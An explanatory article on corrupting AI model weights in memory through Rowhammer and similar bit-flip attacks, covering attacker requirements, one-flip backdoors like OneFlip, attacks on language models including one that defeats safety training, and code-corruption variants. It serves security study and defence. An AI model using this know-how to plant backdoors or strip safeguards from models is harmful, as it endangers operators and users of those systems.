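# Corrupting an AI model's weights on a shared server: the access an attacker needs and who could get it

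## What must an attacker have before they can corrupt a running model?

A weight-corruption attack changes an AI model's weights in a computer's memory while the model is in use. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. Together with the model's architecture, the fixed arrangement of calculations that uses them, they determine its output for any given input. The attacker changes only the copy in memory, leaving the training data and the model file on disk untouched. Inspecting the model before deployment therefore does not help, as Roy, Wang and colleagues point out in *ROBBIN* (2026), because nothing is wrong with it yet. The most studied method, Rowhammer, exploits an electrical weakness of ordinary computer memory and requires only software.

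### Weights and where they lie

A small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, a large language model hundreds of billions or more. A full-precision model stores each weight in 32 bits, in a format that resembles scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, eight give the exponent and the remaining 23 give the mantissa, the digits that the exponent scales:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + mantissa)

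The effect of a bit flip (a stored 0 that becomes a 1, or the reverse, without anyone writing it) depends on which of a weight's 32 bits flips. *Rowhammer-Based Trojan Injection* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the OneFlip attack, uses the weight 0.75 as an example. Flipping the sign bit turns it into −0.75, and flipping a bit in the mantissa can turn it into 0.875. Flipping one of the exponent bits doubles it to 1.5, while flipping another raises it to about 2.5 × 10^38, which is enough to overwhelm everything else the model calculates. Many models store weights more compactly as 8-bit integers, a practice known as quantisation. One flip can then change a weight by at most 128 steps on a scale of 256.

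Before a model can answer requests, the server reads its weights from disk into host memory, the DRAM that serves the central processor (CPU). *BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) describes the two usual hardware arrangements after that. If the server has a separate graphics processor (GPU), it copies the weights into the GPU's own memory, and the GPU works from that copy. If one chip combines the CPU and GPU, the two share a single pool of memory, so a program on the CPU that corrupts the pool also corrupts what the GPU computes.

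Wang and colleagues treat the copy of the weights on a separate card as safe from an attacker on the CPU, but an attacker who can run programs on the card itself may be able to corrupt it. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrates the first Rowhammer bit flips in GPU memory, on NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud customers can also rent. The location of the weights therefore determines which processor the attacker's program has to run on.

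### How DRAM loses a bit

DRAM, the main memory of both CPUs and GPUs, stores each bit in a cell as the presence or absence of charge in a microscopic capacitor. The charge leaks away within a fraction of a second, so the hardware rewrites every cell at regular intervals. According to Roy and colleagues, the interval is typically 64 milliseconds in the DDR3 and DDR4 memory of ordinary computers. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives an interval of 32 milliseconds for GDDR6, the memory on workstation graphics cards.

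Each memory bank contains thousands of rows of cells. To read one cell, the hardware has to open the entire row and copy its contents into a buffer, then close the row before it can open another in the same bank. Each opening and closing makes the capacitors in the rows on either side leak charge slightly faster. In normal use this does no harm, because the next refresh restores the charge. But if a program opens one row often enough between refreshes, some cells in the neighbouring rows lose so much charge that the hardware reads them with the wrong value. On the A6000, Lin and colleagues needed about 12,000 openings to flip a bit. The problem arose as manufacturers packed cells closer together to fit more memory on a chip, which increased the electrical interaction between neighbouring rows.

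This kind of flip gets around the usual protections because the attacker never writes to the victim's memory. Operating systems and processors control access by address, and the hardware checks that a program may use an address before letting it read or write there. A program that hammers a row uses only its own addresses, so every access passes the check, but the damage appears in a row the program never accessed.

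### What tenants on a shared server can expect

Cloud providers commonly put several customers, or tenants, on one server, since few of them would keep the whole machine busy. Each tenant typically gets a virtual machine, which behaves like a separate computer but uses a share of the server's processor time and memory. Supervising software assigns each virtual machine a portion of memory, and the processor blocks any attempt to access memory outside that portion. This isolation is meant to guarantee that tenants, who are usually strangers to one another, can't read or change each other's data or take control of the server, even if one of them is malicious.

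The guarantee depends on control of addresses, but the tenants' data may be in adjacent rows of the same chip. Rowhammer attacks on virtual machines predate interest in AI models and have had other targets. The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) describes one called Phoenix, which could be used to flip bits in a co-located virtual machine's cryptographic keys to defeat its login checks. A model's weights are in one respect an easier target than a key, because they take up far more memory.

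Tenants can also share GPUs. In time-slicing, the simplest arrangement, several users take turns on one card, and one user's data can stay in the card's memory while another's program runs. TNW's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls time-slicing common in cloud AI services. Lin and colleagues used this arrangement to make one user's program damage another user's model. Providers use stricter ways of dividing a card mainly on large data-centre accelerators with a different kind of memory, HBM. *GPUBreach*, a May 2026 paper on GPU attacks, excludes these methods, citing the lack of any demonstrated Rowhammer attack on HBM.

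### The conditions

Qiang Zeng, who led the OneFlip research at George Mason University in Virginia, has put the requirements very briefly. In SecurityWeek's *OneFlip* he names "only two conditions": the attacker knows the model's weights, and the attacker's code runs on the same physical machine as the model. The slides with which Li and colleagues presented the paper add a small set of ordinary inputs. Both versions take it for granted that the memory can flip and that a usable weight can end up on a cell that flips, and these are substantial assumptions. Spelled out, the conditions are these:

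1. Knowledge of the model. To choose a bit whose change will have the desired effect, the attacker needs white-box access, meaning the architecture and the values of the weights. Anyone can download these for an open-weight model; for a model that a company keeps to itself they are hard to come by. The ordinary inputs are a minor matter. Li and colleagues varied their number from 32 to 4,096 images and found that it made little difference.

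2. Code on the same machine. The attacker's program has to run on the physical computer that holds the model, a situation known as co-location. It usually needs no special rights there. Roy and colleagues assume an unprivileged user, and the attacker in *GPUBreach* only has to be able to run ordinary user-level programs on the GPU.

3. Memory that flips. Chips differ greatly, even within one type. Lin and colleagues got flips on the A6000 but none on an RTX 3080, which also uses GDDR6, and none on an A100, which uses HBM. Some memory also stores error-correcting codes (ECC), extra bits that let it repair or report a flip.

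4. The right data on a weak cell. Even in vulnerable memory very few cells flip, about 0.05 per cent by the figure that Roy and colleagues cite, or one in two thousand. A weak cell may flip from 0 to 1 but not from 1 to 0, or the other way round, so the stored bit has to have the right value too. The attacker must find out where the weak cells are and then get the chosen part of the model to lie on them.

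5. For a backdoor, a way to feed the model a trigger. A backdoor is a hidden change that makes the model misbehave only on inputs with a chosen pattern, the trigger. Someone has to present that pattern, for instance by sending an image to a public service or by sticking a patch on a road sign that a car's camera will see. An attacker who merely wants to wreck the model's accuracy can do without this.

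The fourth condition, which short accounts tend to leave out, requires the attacker to spend time on the same machine that will run the victim's model. The pattern of weak memory cells differs from chip to chip, even between chips of the same design from the same factory, so an attacker can't map the cells on one computer and use that map on another. The attacker must also still have access to the machine, or regain it, when the model is in memory. Roy and colleagues acknowledge this when they assume a fixed platform on which the same model is deployed repeatedly, so that one round of mapping can be used for many attacks. That assumption may well fail on a cloud service that moves customers from server to server.

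The number of flips an attack needs also matters, because weak memory cells are sparse and unpredictable, and each bit the attacker needs to flip must coincide with a suitable cell. Li and colleagues therefore set out to build a backdoor from a single flip, and succeeded on image classifiers. Roy and colleagues object that even one match isn't guaranteed on a given chip, and that hammering also tends to flip unintended bits. Their own method starts with the flips that a particular chip is known to produce and looks for a backdoor that those flips can make.

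"Code on the same machine" can also involve more powers than the phrase suggests. The attacker in *BridgeHammer* is a separate program without access to the GPU, but it can read the model's file, follow the victim program's progress and pause that program at chosen moments. On a standard Linux system, a program normally needs root, which is full control of the operating system, to pause another user's program. A tenant in a neighbouring virtual machine would have none of these powers by default. The experiment shows that the corruption is possible on shared-memory chips, but it is weaker evidence that a stranger on a well-run cloud server could cause it.

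Not every attack on the weights requires all five conditions in the same form. *GPUBreach* flips bits in the page tables, the records that state which program may use which part of the GPU's memory. Once these are corrupt, the attacker can read and write the GPU's memory at will. They could then change any number of weights without needing a weak cell under any of them, and could in principle read the weights off the card instead of knowing them in advance. The second and third conditions remain, and the fourth now applies to the page tables.

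### The same machine, or hands on the machine

OneFlip requires co-location with the target but not hands-on access, in which the attacker or an accomplice can touch the server's hardware. The two are easy to confuse. The TechRepublic article *AI Security Threat OneFlip Could Make Medical Devices, Self-Driving Cars Vulnerable* (Johnivan, 2025) correctly reports that the attack has to start from the same physical machine that hosts the target, but then plays down the danger because "most would-be attackers will never have physical access to the servers". Most attackers do lack that access, but this doesn't rule out the attack.

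The article's mistake probably came from the word "physical". In the paper by Li and colleagues, it describes the machine on which the attacker's process, a running program, must be present. The word matters because two virtual machines count as separate computers for most purposes but may share the same memory chips. The article applies "physical" to "access" instead, which implies that the attacker must be in the server room. George Mason University's account of the research is clearer. It describes the requirement as the ability to execute code on the machine that hosts the model, and gives the example of cloud tenants whose programs share hardware. Zeng gave SecurityWeek the example of a browser on a desktop or smartphone that runs both the AI system and the attacker's code.

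Some attacks do require hands-on access. Researchers have changed stored bits with lasers, for example, but this takes specialised equipment and a chip with its casing opened, and Roy and colleagues consider Rowhammer more practical by comparison. Hands-on access is limited to people who can enter the data centre, handle the hardware before it arrives, or recruit someone who can. Rowhammer needs only co-location, which is available to anyone in the world who can rent a share of the right server or get a program to run on it. A remote criminal therefore has to be judged against the five conditions. If the attack needed hands-on access, that criminal could be ruled out almost at once, leaving mostly the state-sponsored attackers whom Johnivan considers better placed.

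A few attacks fit neither description. The security firm Eclypsium remotely altered a model's weights through the auxiliary processors that data centres use to run and manage their servers, according to Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*. The attacker generally needs access to a network that reaches one of these processors, and certain security settings have to be off. The attacker can then write directly to the server's memory in under a minute, without needing weak memory cells. An Nvidia spokesperson responded that the scenarios were not new to the industry and that strong memory access protections can block the attack.

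## What can an attacker achieve by flipping bits in a model?

Most published attacks on model weights have one of two aims. Some wreck the model, so that it does no better than random guessing or produces nonsense. Others plant a backdoor that only the attacker's trigger sets off. Wrecking a model takes less precision, but the victim is more likely to notice it. Researchers have wrecked full-precision image classifiers with a single flip and quantised ones with 2 to 24. Backdoors took tens or hundreds of flips until 2025, when OneFlip planted one with a single flip. Attacks on language models have since pursued other aims, such as changing the answer to one chosen question.

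These numbers come from two kinds of experiment. In a simulation, researchers change the chosen bits in software and watch how the model behaves. In a physical attack, they hammer real memory and can flip only the bits they manage to place on weak cells. A simulation can show that a model is fragile, but not whether anyone could produce the flips.

### Wrecking a classifier

Quantised models are harder to damage than full-precision ones, because one flip can't change an 8-bit weight by much. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) found that 99 per cent of single flips in a quantised model made no observable difference to its accuracy. Even 100 random flips lowered the accuracy of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, by less than 1 per cent. An attacker who wants to ruin such a model with a few flips therefore has to choose the bits carefully.

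DeepHammer chose which bits to flip by estimating how strongly each one affects the model's errors and excluding bits that no weak memory cell in the machine could flip. Yao and colleagues tested it on twelve combinations of model and dataset, ten for images and two for spoken commands. The most fragile model was MobileNet-V2, a compact classifier. Two flips cut its accuracy from 72 per cent to 0.19 per cent on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, where random guessing would score 0.1 per cent. ResNet-18 needed the most flips, 24. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since a model with 132 million weights needed only three flips and one with 270,000 weights needed 21.

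These attacks were carried out on physical hardware, a desktop computer with an Intel processor that held the models' weights in DDR3 main memory. Hammering the 13 bits that ruined one model, VGG-16, took 66 seconds, and every attack finished within ten minutes. Mapping the weak memory cells beforehand took about five hours for each memory bank. The attacks also had to flip only the intended bits, because extra flips tended to reduce the damage.

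The memory in this experiment was unusually vulnerable, with about 600,000 weak cells. To estimate how well the attack would work on sturdier chips, Yao and colleagues kept only a random 0.1 per cent of those cells and repeated the search on four models. Two still fell to chance accuracy. The other two, VGG-16 and ResNet-20, lost less accuracy than the attack was designed to cause. DeepHammer is an old result and used old memory, but Lin and colleagues have since degraded models in GPU memory, with accuracy losses of up to 80 per cent.

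### Backdoors that needed many flips

A backdoor must send nearly every input with the trigger to the class the attacker wants, while hardly changing accuracy on ordinary inputs. Li and colleagues list five earlier methods for planting a backdoor in a running model, all for quantised models. Three needed on the order of a hundred bit flips, and two needed on the order of ten.

Most of that work assumed that Rowhammer could flip any bit the attacker chose. *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (Tol, Islam and colleagues, 2021) tested this assumption on real memory. One of the earlier methods, TBT, had used 44 simulated flips to put a backdoor into ResNet-20, which then classified 95 per cent of images containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. In the memory that Tol and colleagues mapped, only one of the 44 flips was possible, and the success rate fell to under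 5 per cent.

The 44 flips were hard to make because they were all in the model's last layer, which fits on a single page of memory. A page is the block in which an operating system hands out memory, usually 4 kilobytes (KB). The attacker therefore needed one physical page with weak cells in all the right places. Tol and colleagues designed their own method to use no more than one flip per page. It needed ten flips out of the model's 2.2 million bits. They carried it out by hammering DDR4 memory while the model was loaded. The altered ResNet-20 misclassified 93 per cent of triggered images as intended, and its ordinary accuracy fell from 91.8 to 89.0 per cent.

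By their account, this was the first backdoor planted in a classifier with Rowhammer on actual hardware. But the attack didn't scale well. It needed 99 flips for ResNet-18 and 1,475 for ResNet-50, a larger classifier trained on ImageNet.

### OneFlip

Li and colleagues presented OneFlip at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attack targets full-precision image classifiers and relies on both an altered weight and a trigger.

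The earlier layers of an image classifier reduce the image to a few hundred numbers, called features. The final layer computes a score for each class by multiplying every feature by a weight and adding up the results, and the model picks the class with the highest score. OneFlip changes one weight in this final layer, the one that connects a particular feature to the class the attacker wants.

Suppose this weight is the 0.75 from the earlier example, which one flip in the exponent turns into 1.5. In the paper's example, the feature has a value of 0.1 on an ordinary image, so the flip raises its contribution to the class's score from 0.075 to 0.15, which will rarely change the answer. The attacker then adds a trigger, a pattern computed to push this feature up to 10. The feature now contributes 10 × 1.5 = 15, which is usually enough for the chosen class to win.

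The trigger without the flip would still contribute 7.5. But the same feature also feeds into the scores of all the other classes, so raising it helps them too. Most weights in these models lie between −1 and 1, and a weight of 1.5 is large enough for one class to benefit more than the rest. Li and colleagues tested the trigger and the flip separately on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. The trigger alone sent 14 per cent of images to the chosen class, and the flip alone sent 10 per cent, which is what chance would give. Together they sent 99.96 per cent.

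A single bit flip can't usefully make a weight large enough for a faint trigger to work. It can raise a weight that starts below 1 to a little under 2 at most, unless it hits the top bit of the exponent, which makes the weight so large that the model stops working for everyone. Most of the effect therefore has to come from the trigger.

This also explains why OneFlip reverses the usual order. Many earlier methods fixed a trigger and then searched for bits that would make the model respond to it. OneFlip first picks a weight that one flip can change by the right amount, checks that the change does little harm to ordinary accuracy, and only then computes a trigger for it. The attacker therefore loses some control over the trigger's appearance, which depends on the model and the weight. Making the trigger fainter also makes it less effective.

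Li and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets, each with a different model:

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy before the flip | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Triggered images sent to the chosen class | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 categories) | ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% | 1,411 seconds (24 minutes) |
| GTSRB (43 German traffic signs) | VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% | 7,060 seconds (2 hours) |
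| CIFAR-100 (100 categories) | PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% | 16,211 seconds (4.5 hours) |
| ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ViT-B-16 | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% | 259,439 seconds (72 hours) |

On average, 99.6 per cent of triggered images went to the chosen class, and accuracy on ordinary images fell by 0.06 percentage points. The last column gives the time to find usable weights and compute their triggers. The attacker does this offline, before accessing the victim's machine. Li and colleagues used an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, and needing one such card for three days isn't a serious obstacle.

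The 99.6 per cent figure is the share of test images containing the trigger that the model misclassifies once the right bit has flipped. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success, which also depends on getting onto the machine and on which bits can be flipped in its memory. The artifact that Li and colleagues released covers only the offline stage, which they consider sufficient to validate their results. The trigger was also a digital edit to each test image, which is easier to control than a sticker photographed from a moving car.

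For the physical part, Li and colleagues used two desktop-class machines, one with 16 gigabytes of Samsung DDR3 memory and the other with four 8-gigabyte modules of Hynix DDR4. The victim model's weights were in this host memory. The researchers used the H100 for training and the offline search, and did not attack its memory. Across the two machines, they found 22,918 weak cells, of which 11,660 flipped from 0 to 1 and 11,258 from 1 to 0. The same cells stayed vulnerable after a reboot.

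The attacker has to tamper with the input anyway, so how much the flip adds depends on how well input tampering works alone. Li and colleagues compared OneFlip with a method that computes one misleading pattern for all images and leaves the model unchanged. That method succeeded on 29 to 56 per cent of images, depending on the dataset. They also adapted two earlier bit-flip methods to full-precision models, and these needed about 2,000 to 8,000 flips. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older methods, which were designed for 8-bit weights. DeepVenom, which attacks full-precision models during further training, is a better comparison, and it needed 21 to 39 flips. An adapted version of OneFlip can survive some retraining of the model, though Li and colleagues rate the practical risk as low.

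Three of the same researchers soon extended the idea to quantised models, which store weights as small integers. Li, Luo and Zeng (2025) presented this version, SOLEFLIP, in *Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* at ICCV, a computer vision conference. In tests on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it sent an average of 98.9 per cent of triggered images to the chosen class, with an average accuracy loss that rounds to 0.0 per cent. Quantisation therefore doesn't prevent a one-flip backdoor. The paper's supplement reports the same count of weak cells on two machines as the OneFlip paper, 22,918, so the two papers are probably not independent evidence about how common weak cells are.

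### Why one flip is so much easier than two

An attacker may be able to influence which physical page of memory holds a piece of the model, but each bit keeps its position within the page. To flip a particular bit, the attacker therefore needs a page with a suitable weak cell at that bit's position.

The following calculation is an illustration and uses OneFlip's count of weak cells. It assumes that they are spread evenly over all positions, and it treats the cells from both machines as if they were in one memory of 8 gibibytes (GiB), which holds 2,097,152 pages. A 4 KB page has 32,768 bit positions. With 11,660 cells that flip from 0 to 1, the chance that at least one of them matches a given position is

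1 − (1 − 1/32,768)^11,660 ≈ 0.30

So an attacker who needs one particular bit has about a 30 per cent chance of finding a cell for it. If the attack needs two particular bits on the same page, a single physical page must have weak cells at both positions. The expected number of such pages is

2,097,152 × (11,660 / (2,097,152 × 32,768))² ≈ 0.00000006

or about 6 in 100 million. Two bits on different pages are less of a problem, because the attacker can match each of them separately. The chance of matching both is then about 9 per cent. For ten bits on ten pages it is about 6 in a million.

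OneFlip's chance is better than 30 per cent because it needs only one bit and can choose among many. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues counted the final-layer weights with a suitable bit, and the class with the fewest had 69. If all 69 are usable and occupy different positions, the chance that none matches a weak cell is about 2 in 100 billion. Some may fail the later checks on accuracy and on the trigger, but even ten usable bits would give the attacker a 97 per cent chance of a match.

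The result still depends on the memory. If a chip had only 100 cells that flip from 0 to 1, those 69 weights would give a 19 per cent chance of a match. Li and colleagues had far more such cells. Roy and colleagues are therefore right to object that even one match isn't guaranteed on a given chip, although their objection applies more strongly to memory that resists bit flips than to the machines in this experiment.

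Tol and colleagues made a similar calculation for a much weaker DDR3 chip, on which they found 381,962 weak cells in 128 megabytes. They put the chance of finding a suitable page at nearly 1 for one position, 0.03 for two and 0.00003 for three. They assumed 34 weak cells per page, but the total they report works out to about 12, which would make the chance for two positions closer to 0.004. With either number, each extra bit on the same page makes the attack far less likely to work. But their experiment showed that an attack needing ten flips on ten different pages is feasible on memory this weak.

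### Language models

An attacker can ruin a large language model's performance by flipping a few bits. In GenBFA, an attack by Das and colleagues, three flips cut the score of an 8-bit version of Meta's Llama 3 8B from 67.3 per cent to zero, according to *BitFlipScope* (2025). Researchers once expected these models to tolerate a few flips, since no single weight among billions should matter much. An experiment by Almalky and colleagues in 2025 gave this some support, as flipping the signs of weights caused no obvious loss of performance. But a change of sign is mild, and attacks that can flip other bits have done much more damage.

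Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, reduced the number of flips needed to one. They tested seven open-weight models with 1.7 billion to 14 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. In a 16-bit format, the models scored between 53 and 77 per cent before the attack, and each scored zero after one flip. Random guessing would have earned 25 per cent, so the models had probably stopped giving recognisable answers. In each model they found between 8 and 53 bits, any one of which could push the score below chance. Quantisation helped a little. When the attack could change only the 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 tests, and the other three took up to seven.

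GenBFA and SBFA are both simulations, as the overview of earlier work in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) notes. They show that flipping certain bits can ruin a language model. An attacker would still need one of those bits to sit in a weak memory cell, and without knowledge of the weights would have to rely on luck. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) simulated 500 trials on a small language model, giving each bit of the eligible weights a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. Most trials left the model close to normal, but 26 (5.2 per cent) were catastrophic, and in some cases flipping a single bit could reproduce the collapse. Blind flipping can therefore ruin a language model occasionally, though the simulated error rate was very high.

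Gibberish output soon reveals the attack, so several studies look for damage that users would notice less. *SilentStriker* (2025) lowered the accuracy of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on school mathematics problems while keeping its text fluent. This took about 20 flips with 8-bit weights and 40 with a 4-bit format. *BitHydra* (2025) aimed to raise the operator's costs. With one to four flips, more than 90 per cent of prompts produced answers that reached the maximum permitted length, and in one case all 100 test prompts did. Both sets of numbers are best read as measures of how sensitive the models are to bit flips, not as evidence that an attacker could produce those flips in a particular memory chip.

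The attack in this group closest to a backdoor is a later one by the SBFA researchers. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) used fewer than 50 flips to make a model give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In their example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but still answers unrelated questions correctly. The attack has some side effects on other answers, but fewer than earlier methods. The question itself is the trigger, so the input needs no hidden pattern. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* lists a 2026 study by Guo and colleagues on steering a model's content among the attacks demonstrated with physical Rowhammer, and that study appears to be *TFL*.

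Researchers have reported fewer physical attacks on language models. *PrisonBreak* (2024) reports one in which flipping at most 25 bits in the GDDR6 memory of an NVIDIA A6000 was enough to make safety-trained models produce harmful content that they would normally refuse.

*JITterFlip* (2026) needed only one physical flip and didn't touch the weights, so it isn't a weight-corruption attack as defined here. Software that serves a language model translates part of its program into machine code while it runs, and this code sits in host memory even when the model itself runs on a GPU. One Rowhammer flip in that code raised the perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of each of four models by a factor of between 287 and 7 million. Two of the models produced gibberish in longer tests. In another set of attacks, a single flip slowed the models by a factor of between 97 and 125, and a request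 that had taken one model 0.8 seconds took 106. A separate graphics card may therefore protect the weights from an attacker on the CPU, but the model's output still depends on code in host memory that such an attacker can corrupt.

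## Must the attacker have a copy of the model?

An attacker almost always needs an exact copy of the model to plant a backdoor or change one chosen answer, because a random bit flip has only a tiny chance of producing a particular effect. Random flips do occasionally wreck a model, so an attacker who only wants to ruin its output may not need a copy.

### Why a precise change requires the weights

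Most published methods find the bits to flip by calculating gradients. A weight's gradient is the rate at which the model's error would change if that weight moved slightly, and calculating it requires knowing the other weights too. Guo and colleagues use gradients even in SBFA, which only wrecks a language model. SBFA does this with one flip, and the attacker needs the weights to find a bit that can do it among tens of billions of others. For TFL, which changes the answer to a chosen question, the same researchers assume that the attacker has the architecture, the weights and a few sample inputs, but not the training data.

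OneFlip depends on the model's weights, even though it doesn't use gradients to choose which bit to flip. Its CIFAR-10 classifier has about 11 million weights, or some 350 million bits. Li and colleagues counted 789 weights in the final layer that one flip could change by the right amount, so someone flipping bits at random would hit a suitable one about once in 450,000 attempts. They would then need a trigger, which is an image pattern. To compute it, the attacker repeatedly adjusts the pattern and measures how the model's earlier layers respond, which requires a copy of those layers.

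The white-box condition, that the attacker must have a copy of the model, describes the known methods and doesn't prove that a precise attack without the weights is impossible. The bibliography of *Has the Two-Decade-Old Prophecy Come True?* (2025) includes a 2024 USENIX Security paper, *Tossing in the Dark*, on planting backdoors in "gray-box" models, which the attacker knows only in part. *Invisible Hands* (2025) proposes a way to steer language models with bit flips without using weights, gradients or data, partly because calculating gradients for billions of weights takes a lot of computation. If such methods prove reliable, the white-box condition will protect fewer models than most researchers assume.

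### How an attacker could get a copy

The attack is easiest when the victim runs an open-weight model unchanged, because the attacker can search the same file at leisure for useful bits to flip. Li and colleagues used a similar approach in their ImageNet tests, taking ready-made classifiers from PyTorch, a widely used set of machine-learning tools, instead of training their own. On one, a ResNet-18, flipping a single bit made the model assign 99.84 per cent of triggered images to the chosen class. The attacker still has to find out which model the victim runs and in what numerical format, because a list of useful bits for one format doesn't show which bits to flip in another. TFL covers three floating-point formats and one 8-bit integer format.

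If the model is private, someone has to leak or steal it. In 2023, for example, Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to approved researchers, but the weights were circulating on file-sharing networks about a week later. A leaked or stolen copy helps with bit flips only while the company keeps running the same weights.

Some published attacks assume that the attacker can read the victim's model file on the shared machine. *Compiled Models, Built-In Exploits* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists this among the requirements of DeepHammer, and *BridgeHammer* makes a similar assumption. These assumptions are more plausible for two users of one carelessly configured computer than for two cloud tenants.

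The attacker might also read the weights out of the server's memory. The powers described in *GPUBreach* would allow this on a graphics card, but researchers disagree about what weaker methods can achieve. Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Yes, One-Bit-Flip Matters!* (2024), consider it feasible to steal weights through side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use that a computer gives off as it works. Chen and colleagues maintain that no existing attack fully recovers the weights. In their view, theft by Rowhammer or by repeated queries yields a model that behaves like the original but has different weights, so its gradients don't help the attacker choose which bits to flip. The Rowhammer methods also require some of the victim's labelled training data.

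Chen and colleagues have the better argument here. Many different sets of weights can produce nearly the same answers, but the attacker has to flip a particular bit in a particular weight. A stolen copy that only matches the model's answers could therefore be good enough to sell as a rival product but useless for choosing which bit to flip. However, their claim predates the first bit flips in GPU memory, and an attacker who could read the GPU's memory directly would get the exact weights.

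### When the victim retrains the model

Many operators fine-tune a public model, which means training it further on their own data. This may shift every weight slightly, so an attacker with a copy of the original no longer knows the exact weights. Li and colleagues tested how this affects OneFlip by training each of their four models for five more epochs, or passes through the training data, with settings that moved the weights in small steps. They also let the attacker try other exponent bits in the same weight besides the one originally planned.

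| Dataset | Success with the trigger alone, no flip | Mean success after retraining | Best pair of bit and trigger after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 14.26% | 13.29% | 99.88% |
| GTSRB | 4.57% | 5.23% | 99.06% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.36% | 1.40% | 99.93% |
| ImageNet | 0.65% | 2.15% | 98.89% |

Every retrained model still had at least one pair of bit and trigger that worked on about 99 per cent of images, although the attack failed on average. On three of the four datasets, the mean success rate was within one percentage point of what the trigger achieves with no bit flipped.

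Li and colleagues found the best pairs by measuring them on the retrained models, which an attacker without the new weights can't do. They show no way to identify the best pair in advance. The triggers carry over fairly well, since they still increase the features they were computed for, with the largest change on ImageNet. The attacker's main difficulty is therefore knowing which bit to flip.

The attacker could use trial and error, flipping a bit, sending the service a few images with the trigger and checking whether it misclassifies them. But each attempt needs a weak memory cell in the right position, takes time and leaves another altered weight in the model. The original CIFAR-10 model had 789 candidate weights and the ImageNet model had 57,574. If only a handful still work after retraining, the search could be hopeless.

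It isn't clear that so few of the planned flips survive fine-tuning. Li and colleagues say their mean covers all the pairs of weight and trigger, so it may include many that never worked well. Cai, Zhang and colleagues report in *WBP* that fine-tuning leaves the exponent bits of most weights unchanged, which would suggest that many of the planned flips should still work. A mean and a maximum can't settle the question, but the share of originally successful pairs that still succeed would help.

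The test also favored the attacker because the retrained models kept the same task, training data and final layer. An operator who adapts a public model to a new task usually replaces the final layer, as Cai and colleagues describe, which removes the weight that OneFlip would have changed.

### Attacking a model while the victim fine-tunes it

Cai and colleagues designed weight bit poisoning (WBP) to attack a model while the victim fine-tunes it. The victim downloads a public image model, gives it a new final layer and fine-tunes the whole model on a remote machine. The attacker has the public model and a few hundred public images, but doesn't know the victim's task, data or training settings. During the training, the attacker flips bits in the earlier layers one at a time, so that those layers respond quite differently to an image with the trigger than to any ordinary image. The new final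 layer will then probably misclassify images with the trigger, whatever it learns to recognise.

The researchers tested WBP on six models, with four tasks each. Of its two versions, the one that needed fewer bit flips used 26 on average, and as few as 11, to make the models misclassify 99.3 per cent of triggered images. An older backdoor method, which they adapted to bit flips for comparison, reached only 23 per cent with 500 flips. When the victim trained for ten times as long, WBP's success rate still averaged 97.5 per cent across four models. Because the flips happen during training, the victim saves the backdoor along with the finished model, and restarting the server doesn't remove it.

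The attacker can't choose which wrong answer the model will give, because they don't know what the possible answers are. In one test, a model fine-tuned on traffic signs put the triggered images into class 38. A real attacker would have discovered this only by trying the trigger afterwards.

WBP is also harder to carry out than OneFlip. It needs at least 11 flips in the right places instead of one, and the attacker has to be on the machine during fine-tuning, which may last only hours, whereas the finished model may stay in use for months. Cai and colleagues mapped weak cells only in DDR4 main memory, not in the memory of a separate GPU.

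### Corrupting the code instead of the weights

Two other attacks require even less knowledge because, like JITterFlip, they leave the weights alone and corrupt the program that does the model's calculations.

The FrameFlip attack by Li, Wang and colleagues targets OpenBLAS, a library of mathematical routines that PyTorch, TensorFlow and other machine-learning frameworks can use to multiply matrices. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. Flipping one bit reverses a yes-or-no decision in the multiplication routine, so the program takes the wrong branch every time it gets there. The routine then produces wrong results even though the weights are still correct. The attacker has to know which framework the victim uses but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

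The researchers tried this on ten combinations of image classifier and dataset, running on an Intel processor with DDR4 memory. Accuracy fell to the level of random guessing or below in all ten. Three ImageNet classifiers dropped from between 72 and 76 per cent to zero. Li, Wang and colleagues explain that the flip causes the same error every time, so a model that was usually right becomes consistently wrong instead of random. Several of the flips worked on all ten combinations, so an attacker could choose one in advance by testing it on a model of their own.

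FrameFlip, as tested, only wrecks a model. It cannot single out images with a trigger, and an operator is likely to notice a classifier that gets everything wrong. It also requires the model to run on a CPU under Linux or a similar system, and the victim's program must load the library as a separate shared file instead of having it built in. Li, Wang and colleagues did not explore GPUs, which use other libraries.

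Chen and colleagues found a related weakness in compiled models. Some operators use a compiler to turn a model into a program that runs directly on an ordinary processor or a small device. The model's structure then becomes part of the program's machine code, where a bit flip can damage it. The attacker needs to know the structure and the compiler, but not the weights. Chen and colleagues consider this assumption realistic because most commercial models build on published designs.

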